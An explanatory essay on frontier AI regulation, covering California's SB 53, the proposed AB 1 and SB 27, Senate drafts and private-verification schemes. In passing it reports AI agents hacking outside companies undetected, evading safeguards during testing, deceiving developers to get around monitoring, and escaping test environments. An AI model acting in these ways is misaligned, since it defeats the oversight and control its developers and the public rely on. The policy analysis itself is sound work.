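# Government regulation of frontier AI safety: its limits and the roles of third parties

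## What a frontier AI safety regime has to do

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and institutions that governments use to try to keep the most capable general-purpose AI systems from doing serious harm. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems. Lawmakers are most concerned about help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape the control of the people running them. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models. In the United States, the states have moved first. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

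An AI safety law needs people to test models and read companies' security logs. Much of the dispute is over who should do this: civil servants, private auditors, the companies' own staff, or outside researchers and campaigners.

### Frontier models, frontier developers and third parties

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad range of general tests is no more than twelve months behind the best.

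Lawmakers often use the amount of computation that goes into training as a stand-in for a model's ability. A company can estimate that figure before training begins, so it can tell whether the law will apply. Brundage and colleagues accept that this stand-in is easier to administer than a direct measure of ability, but show how it goes wrong. Early rules were based on pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a mass of text. Since then, developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward, and on letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. A threshold based only on pre-training leaves out the computation used for both.

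A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, not one that only builds products on another company's model. In AI policy, "third party" usually means a body that is neither the developer nor the government, such as an auditor, standards body, insurer or campaign group.

### Five tasks

Any safety regime for frontier AI has to get five things done, whoever does them.

1. Set a standard. Somebody has to state what counts as safe enough, or at least what a developer must do to find out.
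2. See inside the developer. Unreleased models, training records, security arrangements and unflattering test results are mostly not public.
3. Judge the evidence. Somebody has to decide whether what they have seen meets the standard, which takes expertise as well as access.
4. Compel a change. If the evidence falls short, somebody needs the power to make the developer fix the fault, pay a fine or hold back a release.
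5. Repair harm. When prevention fails, somebody has to contain the damage, compensate the people hurt and find out what went wrong.

Brundage and colleagues use a coarser division into standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. Splitting the evidence into seeing and judging seems useful because an organization may be able to do only one of them. For example, an agency may have a legal right to a company's files but no staff who can interpret them, and a university laboratory with the right experts may lack access.

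Building safety shows how public and private bodies can divide the work of regulation. In much of the United States, the International Code Council, a private non-profit association, writes a model building code, which a state or city then makes law. A municipal inspector visits the site, but the owner commonly hires a city-approved private firm to test structural welds and poured concrete. The city's building department can order work to stop and decides whether anyone may move in. If a balcony collapses anyway, courts and insurers settle who pays.

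This inspection system is both public and private. The city has kept the power to stop work but has handed over most of the drafting and much of the inspecting to private parties. In AI, the choice between government and third parties is likewise separate for each of the five tasks. Someone can consistently want a private body to design the tests, a public agency to block dangerous releases and the courts to deal with the damage. The choices do constrain each other, since an audit does little good if nobody can make the company fix the faults it finds.

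Building inspectors can take their standard for granted because building codes rest on a long record of fires and collapses, but the standard is the least settled part of a frontier AI safety regime. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about which AI risks matter most or how they would arise, and reports that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they want to measure.

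### Standards, evaluations, audits and certificates

People use these four words loosely, which matters because a company can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model even if the model has not passed anything.

A standard is a stated requirement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking whether requirements are met, allows the requirement to be detailed or general and to appear in a regulation or a technical specification.

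An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance how often it completes a set of hacking exercises. ISO's guide *Conformity assessment* gives the blood test as an example of testing. A doctor needs a reference range to interpret a blood test result, and an evaluation result likewise needs a standard for comparison.

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the requirements must be set before the audit starts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to confirm particular claims, such as how much computation a training run used, and to compare the company's practices with outside standards. Confirming claims is not enough, they argue, because a company may claim very little. Their example is "we thought about safety before deploying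 this system", which an auditor could verify without learning much.

Certification is an independent body's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets specific requirements. ISO/IEC notes that it is not a legal guarantee.

Evaluation, standard-setting, auditing and certification are separate steps, and each can happen without the next. An evaluation might find that a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises. A standard could be a rule that any model scoring above 50 percent needs extra safeguards before release. An audit would establish whether the company ran the exercises properly and whether the safeguards exist and work. If satisfied, the auditor would issue a certificate to inform customers.

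It also matters who does the checking. ISO/IEC classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer or business partner. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Brundage and colleagues give milk as an example of a product that goes through more than one kind of check. The farmer tests it, and the processing plant, which is the farmer's customer, tests it again on arrival.

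Under this scheme, a consultant whom the company hires and controls still counts as first-party, so an outside firm's name on a report does not establish independence. ISO/IEC classes regulators and consumer groups as second parties, alongside customers, because they act for users. In AI policy, a consumer group usually counts as a third party, so the term can cover different groups in AI bills and product-safety standards.

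### The baseline: California's SB 53

Most current American proposals respond in some way to California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It became law on September 29, 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a broader bill. The provisions below come from the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws.

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers use tens of thousands of chips. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which partly addresses the objection to thresholds on pre-training. It excludes the computation that the finished model uses to answer. Anyone who has trained such a model,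 or begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

That covers only a handful of companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, which also reports a worry that firms will deliberately stay just under the two thresholds. The large developers have the heavier duties.

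| Duty | Who owes it | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | At or before release |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments covering internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
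| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The act lists ten subjects that the plan must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the use of third parties to assess risk. Several companies had already promised to write such plans. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), a press release from the bill's sponsor, presents the law as making those voluntary commitments mandatory. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details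 from the published version, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The plan must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

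The act's definition of "critical safety incident" is also narrow, because three of the four kinds it lists require that harm has already happened. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and nobody is hurt as a result, the developer need not report the theft under this heading. The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

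Reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

The act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. This protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed contractors from the protection. Other employees keep whatever rights they have under California's general whistleblower law.

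The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

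### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) proposed that the state adopt a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, government lets developers design their own safety practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and has them disclose the evidence. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

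SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments of transparency. The Legislature copied that sentence almost word for word into the act's findings but left out third-party evaluations. A July 2025 draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it can apparently comply by disclosing that they were not involved at all.

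The act leaves gaps in all five tasks. Each developer sets its own standard, since the act lists subjects to cover but sets no required level of safety. The state receives documents, incident reports and whatever employees bring forward, but the act gives no agency a right to enter a developer's premises or test its models. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but nobody is responsible for judging whether a safety framework is good enough. The Attorney General can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework, but the act creates no power to delay a release. The act adds no remedy for people harmed by a frontier model, though it leaves existing ones in place.

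There are four broad positions on who should fill these gaps. Advocates of a state regulator want a public agency that can examine frontier models and order a developer to change or withhold one. Advocates of private verification want government to set the required outcomes and approve private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to check whether developers achieve those outcomes. Supporters of industry standards and self-governance want developers and technical bodies to write the detailed rules, and companies to be accountable for following them. Supporters of civil society oversight want researchers, campaign groups, whistleblowers and journalists to have enough information and legal protection to scrutinise developers and their overseers.

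## The case for a state regulator with power to compel

Supporters of a state regulator start from who would get hurt. If a model helps someone to make a pathogen, or breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital's computers, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the company that built it. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Much of the harm from a frontier AI disaster would fall on people who are not the developer's customers, and who therefore can't protect themselves by buying elsewhere.
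2. Developers compete, so one that slows down alone to make its models safer loses ground to those that don't.
3. Only the state can lawfully force a company to open its records, stop a release or punish a breach.
4. Only the state answers to voters, who include the people at risk.

Therefore the state should set a minimum level of safety and have the power to enforce it before anyone is hurt.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The usual remedy is to let the victims sue, but this works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $1 billion in profit and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. The testing would prevent $5 billion in expected damage. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, no court can take more than that, so the testing reduces the company's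 expected liability by only $500 million. The company makes more money by skipping the tests, even if the law holds it liable for all the harm it causes.

The argument depends most on the premise about competition. A conscientious company could choose to lose the $1 billion, but if a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public would be hardly any safer. A rule that binds every developer removes this problem. If developers could reliably hold back together by private agreement, much of the case for compulsion would disappear. The other premises are harder to dispute, because the state's monopoly on lawful force is close to a definition and few people deny that outsiders would suffer.

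Some industry leaders now talk as if they accept the premise. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December 2026 that governments will need to define the safe frontier in law in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). This is modest evidence, because a large company may also favor rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

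The same premise is a problem for its supporters, because a law restrains only the developers it can reach. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that Congress could add guardrails without harming America's ability to stay ahead in the AI race. That claim is harder to accept the more strongly someone believes that slowing down alone is a disadvantage, unless the United States is far enough ahead to slow down safely or other countries adopt similar rules.

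In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and more than a dozen other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They wrote that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

### A duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming other people, such as the one drivers owe to pedestrians. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking the safety plan it wrote. A duty of care would let a court or an agency ask whether the plan was good enough.

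In September 2026 Thune was negotiating a bill of this kind with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senate aides told Reuters that it would require companies with the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to a report published three days later (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

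Victims usually enforce a duty of care by suing after they are injured. The secretary's powers matter because they let an official ask for the evidence before anyone is injured.

The weak point is the word "reasonable", which Reuters could not define. Courts have more than a century of collision cases from which to judge what a reasonable driver does, but almost nothing comparable for frontier AI. A developer would probably say that it took the same precautions as everybody else, though American judges don't have to accept that answer. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most of the industry did without them. But radios were cheap and obviously useful, and nobody can yet name an equivalent precaution for a model that might deceive its testers.

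### Approval before release

Approval can work in two ways. Under a licensing rule, a developer cannot put a model on the market until an agency approves it, as with a new medicine. Under a blocking power, the developer may go ahead unless the agency objects. Licensing puts the burden of delay and doubt on the developer, which therefore has every reason to produce good evidence quickly. An agency with only a blocking power has to find the danger itself, in time to block the model.

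Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let Washington block the release of models it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how far this power would extend, and the draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. The negotiators had published no text as of September 14 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). President Trump suggested the same day that he would not sign new rules because he thought existing powers were adequate. The draft is therefore better evidence of what senior senators in both parties would consider than of what the federal government is about to do.

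Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a separate framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes its six points. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as loss of control and AI agents that escape their test environments. Government and outside testers would then test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Models that show dangerous capabilities, or that might improve themselves past their safety controls, would face heavier review.

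Cantwell's position has moved a long way since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards. Her framework still doesn't say what happens to a model that fails, and without a power to stop the model, continuous testing mostly produces better-informed warnings. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement would be worked out in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties.

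Any control on release also fails to cover the period when developers use their models internally before selling them. The groups that signed ARI's letter complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. A model could attack outside computers from inside a laboratory before any release rule applied to it. The signatories therefore want models examined before internal deployment too.

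### Evaluators assigned by the state

California's answer to this gap is to put outsiders in the laboratory. On September 18, 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on AI safety, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and to AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Newsom gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on at least four changes to the law:

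- stationing independent verification organizations (IVOs) inside large developers to carry out periodic audits
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works
- a wider definition of critical safety incident, to take in loss of control.

The agency consulted four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political theorist Rob Reich. Its recommendations came out on November 18 and go beyond the order's list. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. Developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could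 order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Newsom rejected some of this in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits and the ability to shut models down promptly, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Newsroom America reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

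Lawmakers introduced the first bills on December 7. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. Most of the AB 1 provisions below appear in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The computation threshold is from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the two main bills.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (as introduced) |
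| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| What makes a developer "large" | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline where lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
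| Outside evaluators | None required | Assigned by the state to large developers and embedded in them |
| Emergency orders | None | Issued by the Office of Emergency Services |

Because AB 1 uses research spending instead of revenue to decide who is covered, it would include a well-funded company that is training a very powerful model but has nothing to sell yet. Such a company escapes the heavier duties of SB 53. AB 1's lower computation threshold also brings in smaller models, and so probably more developers.

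An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access. An outsider who tests a finished model for two weeks sees what the company has prepared, when the company chooses. An embedded evaluator who is there all year might learn that engineers have turned off a monitoring system to save money, or that staff began using a new model before anyone had finished assessing it. AB 1 would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before both internal use and release, and an evaluator on site is well placed to notice if they don't.

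Having the state assign evaluators also prevents a company from choosing agreeable ones or declining to renew their contract after a bad report.

### Emergency orders

Emergency orders let a regulator respond to an incident that standards and tests did not prevent. Under AB 1, the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about it. Officials could also halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

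The power to order a shutdown is valuable because it is fast. Lawsuits take months, and fines come after the damage. If a model is copying itself onto other companies' servers, the state needs an official who can order the developer to shut it down that afternoon. The order only helps if the developer is able to comply, which is why the November recommendations pair shutdown authority with verified containment protocols. A shutdown order also does little about copies that have already left the developer's machines.

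The state also has to know that something is wrong. AB 1's shorter reporting deadlines make sense because an emergency power is of little use to an agency that hears about the emergency two weeks later. Its wider definition of an incident also makes sense. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for a report. But developers can't report intrusions they haven't noticed, and some of those described in Newsom's order went unnoticed for months.

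### Limits on AI that builds AI

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most ambitious of these proposals because it would slow AI research. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta unveiled it on December 7. The bill responds to developers' increasing use of AI models to do AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, capabilities could advance faster than anyone can test them, and the other instruments would always be applied to outdated models.

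*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The writers belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill's main limits would start on April 1, 2027, and would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

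One limit would cap the percentage of a developer's computing power that could go to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. At 40 percent, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 chips could use 40,000 of them for research and the rest only for other purposes, such as serving customers.

The other limit is a waiting period, whose length is also unspecified. During this period, which would start when a model's weights last changed, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, but could still train it, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work. With a three-month wait, a developer that finished a model on June 1 could sell access to it that day but could not use it to help design its successor until September 1.

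From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways, or require developers to devote a minimum share of their computation to safety. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models' capabilities, how they divide their computation, and what their employees say about how much AI speeds up their work.

Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year or so, on a quite optimistic estimate. They want it to pass, so their criticisms are more informative than their praise. They worry most about the exemption for models below 10²⁵ operations. Training methods improve quickly, so a small new model can outperform a large old one, and a developer could avoid the wait by doing its research with small models. It could also avoid the wait through its customers. A start-up could use the developer's newest model for AI research from the first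 day, and the results might get back to the developer.

Enforcement looks weaker still. Each developer could choose how to count its own computation, and independent verification of the reports would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit the reports, so the cap would depend on the companies' own figures. The embedded evaluators in AB 1 might fill part of the gap if both bills pass. The maximum fine, at least, is more serious than SB 53's $1 million per violation. It is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation on each day, though the bill leaves this percentage blank too.

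### Bad rules, incumbents and politics

One danger of powers this strong is that a legislature writes a poor rule and then can't get rid of it. The 10²⁵ exemption in SB 27, which has not yet been voted on, may already be such a rule. Supporters can answer that the details need not be permanent. Cantwell wants NIST to update its standards as risks change, and SB 27 would let an agency adjust the limits. That is a decent answer if the agency is competent, but companies can't plan around rules that officials can rewrite.

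Mowshowitz instead concedes the objection but argues that urgency outweighs it. He writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He endorses it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Lifland and colleagues reason similarly, and their median forecasts for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers all fall in 2027. Someone who expects the same development in 2040 has much less reason to accept a hurried law, so a good part of the dispute over SB 27 is about forecasts.

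A second objection is that regulation favours incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators and a newcomer may not be able to. Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in both bills fall only on frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be the ones disadvantaged. This seems right for most start-ups, which spend nowhere near $100 million a year on frontier research. It is less convincing for a challenger just below that threshold, which would take on an embedded evaluator and new duties just as it began to compete seriously. A percentage cap on computation also preserves the existing ranking to some extent, since a company with twice the chips would be allowed to do twice the research. Nor does the reply cover the November recommendations, which call for baseline standards that *all* AI companies must follow. Those could burden small firms unless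 the legislature scales them to risk.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials could misuse this power for political ends. An official who can block a release could delay a model because its developer criticised the government, or because the president dislikes the model's answers, and call it a safety decision. The Senate draft guards against this by covering catastrophic risks rather than safety in general, and by letting the company go to federal court. Cruz has also said he wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. But a court can review only a decision that an official has made, and a company that expects trouble with its next three models may give in to a quiet threat instead of suing.

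A government can also misuse its powers by failing to use them. Trump's comments in September suggest that an administration hostile to new AI rules might have left the draft's powers unused even if Congress had granted them. Supporters count accountability to voters as an advantage of public authority. It may be one over several elections, but between elections much depends on whoever is in office.

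### Who would do the testing

In a strictly government-only regime, civil servants would write the standards, run the tests and enforce the results. Few current proposals go that far. Even AB 1, which would let a state agency issue emergency orders, relies on outside evaluators to learn what is happening inside a developer. California's November recommendations call for independent testing and verification, and the groups behind ARI's letter want mandatory audits that are independent of the companies.

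Externalities and competition are reasons not to let a developer refuse a test or ignore the result, but they don't require the tester to be a public employee. Cantwell's committee aide suggested dividing the work by subject. Government specialists would test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, since that calls for national security expertise, while outside testers might be better placed to examine whether AI agents deceive their operators and escape. The Senate draft comes closest of the proposals here to a purely public regime, because the commerce secretary could send the government's own auditors.

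## The case for private verifiers licensed by government

Supporters of private verification doubt that governments can hire enough auditors who understand what they find inside an AI company. They would have the government decide how much risk is acceptable and license private organizations to do the auditing.

The theory comes from Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts California consulted before its November recommendations, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that ordinary regulation has a "technical deficit". A legislature can say that models must not help terrorists, but it struggles to turn that into requirements an engineer can test. They say that leaving the problem to industry creates a "democratic deficit", because unelected people then decide which risks the public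 should bear. One of their examples is a 2021 technical report on bias from the standards body ISO. It offers statistical measures of unfairness, whereas elsewhere in the economy judges, juries and specialist regulators who answer to the public decide what counts as discrimination.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's solution is a regulatory market, in which government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private regulators to secure them. It works like this:

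1. Government fixes an outcome. This may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Government requires every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and can switch.
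4. The regulators compete for customers on cost and efficiency.
5. Each regulator checks its customers. With government's authorization, it can also impose requirements on them and collect fines.
6. Government audits the regulators, and can suspend or revoke the license of any that fall short.

Competition among private regulators should lower costs without lowering safety, because a regulator that relaxed its tests to attract customers would fail to achieve the outcome the government requires and lose its license. That threat is realistic only if companies can switch regulators easily and the field is big enough to support several. Government might have to cap each regulator's market share.

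Hadfield and Clark use red-teaming as an example, in which testers attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. Government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. A group of experts would then judge the firms that applied for a license. They might assess whether a firm's approval of a model justifies high confidence that the best available attacks on it would not help non-state groups make certain toxins. At first the experts would have to decide case by case what "high confidence" means. Over time they could add more specific requirements or numerical limits.

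### Why private verifiers might adapt faster

Suppose researchers publish a new way to get past models' safety filters. If an agency's rules list the attacks that a model must withstand, the agency has to draft an amendment, take comments and adopt it before developers have to test for the new attack. A licensed red-teaming firm could add the attack to its tests within days, and would have to if its license required protection against the best available methods. The law wouldn't need to change, because it wouldn't list particular attacks.

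Hadfield and Clark also expect a guaranteed market to attract private investment in what they call regulatory technology, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform. They think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools. A private regulator could get licenses from many countries or states and spread the cost of developing a test over more customers.

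Hadfield and Clark's own survey of AI law includes evidence against their argument, because it shows that a state can write detailed technical requirements quickly. A Chinese standards body has written tests for generative AI that require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the sample questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark reply that nobody knows how these rules affect the quality and cost of the systems. They also point out that the Chinese party-state can see inside its AI companies in a way that Western governments can't.

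A bigger problem is that government may be unable to measure the outcome. Self-driving cars crash often enough for an agency to compare one private regulator's record with another's, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Two verifiers might each have one client, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the other with a 1 in 100 chance. The more dangerous client would still have about a 90 percent chance of causing no catastrophe in ten years, in which case its verifier would look just as good as the other.

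The licensing agency therefore has to judge the verifiers' methods, which takes much of the expertise that government is said to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to develop it. This is still less work than testing every model, since an agency might need to understand the methods of only four or five firms. But if the agency can't tell good tests from bad ones, competition on cost will favor the bad ones.

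### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. A developer that opted in would have to meet a private body's published standards for safety and security, and the body would audit it once a year. In exchange, the developer would get a safe harbor from tort liability, so victims could not sue it for damages when its customers caused harm by misusing its models.

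Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. If a fraudster cheats people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He argues that without similar protection for AI, judges and juries with no special expertise will set the first real safety standards, in whatever order accidents lead to lawsuits. The comparison is imperfect because a phone company has no practical way to block fraudulent calls, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who make them. Ball himself says developers should monitor for illicit requests.

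The safe harbor would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and defrauded strangers, those strangers could still sue the company. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that OpenAI's agents have got around safeguards during testing and entered outside computer systems, which makes the exclusion for a developer's own use look more important.

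Ball also gives government a smaller role. A commission would license private bodies based on their technical competence and independence from industry, but it would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would write the standards. Lawmakers could set numerical targets later, once there was more data on actual harms. Ball wants to protect the system from political interference and let different approaches compete. He expects AI agents to become good at writing evaluations and monitoring companies, so he would give the private bodies almost complete freedom to choose their methods. The drawback is that a private body would decide what level of safety is sufficient, which is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark set out to fix.

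Ball relies on a kind of collective punishment to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator. If companies A and B both choose a lax private regulator and one of B's models then does great damage, the commission can revoke the regulator's license, and A loses its legal protection along with B. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator with a bad reputation. This might work well with fifty developers and ten regulators, but with five developers and two regulators, revoking a license could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might not dare to do it. Ball calls the power "a blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct.

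### Fathom and the IVO

Most current bills use the term IVO, which comes from a model promoted by Fathom, a non-profit. The model combines Hadfield and Clark's proposal that government set the outcomes with Ball's proposal that participation be voluntary. Hadfield and Freedman explain in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that the IVOs, not the developers, would design and run the tests. The state could revoke an IVO's license if its plan proved misleading, if it lost its independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete.

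Developers would join for the legal and commercial benefits. An IVO's approval would help a company defend itself in court. A bill in Ohio would go further and create a rebuttable presumption that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, so the court would assume this until the victim proved otherwise. Insurers could charge verified companies less, and large customers, including governments, could buy only from them.

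Incentives like these may not be enough for the worst risks, since a developer could decide that the benefits of joining weren't worth the scrutiny. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June 2026, proposes making verification compulsory for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, but would keep it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification.

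This is quite a big concession, because competition was the reason to expect better and cheaper tests, and the risks in Fathom's compulsory tier are the ones that frontier AI laws mainly address. If only one or two IVOs end up checking for those risks, the case for private verification depends on their ability to hire specialists and change their methods quickly. A well-funded public agency with flexible hiring rules might be able to do both.

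These proposals come from closely connected people, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent endorsements. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his framework, and Hadfield's co-author Andrew Freedman is Fathom's chief executive.

### Checking promises and testing products

Fathom wants "real evaluation, not a transparency audit". The two are easy to confuse because both involve an outside expert and end in a report.

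Suppose a developer's safety framework says it will test whether each new model can help make pathogens, and will add filters to any model that scores above 50 percent. An auditor checking whether the company kept this promise will ask for the test records and confirm the filters are in place. The auditor can approve an unfiltered model that scored 49 percent, even if that score is dangerously high. A verifier who tests the product will instead attack the model using methods of the verifier's choosing, and compare the result with a limit the company did not choose.

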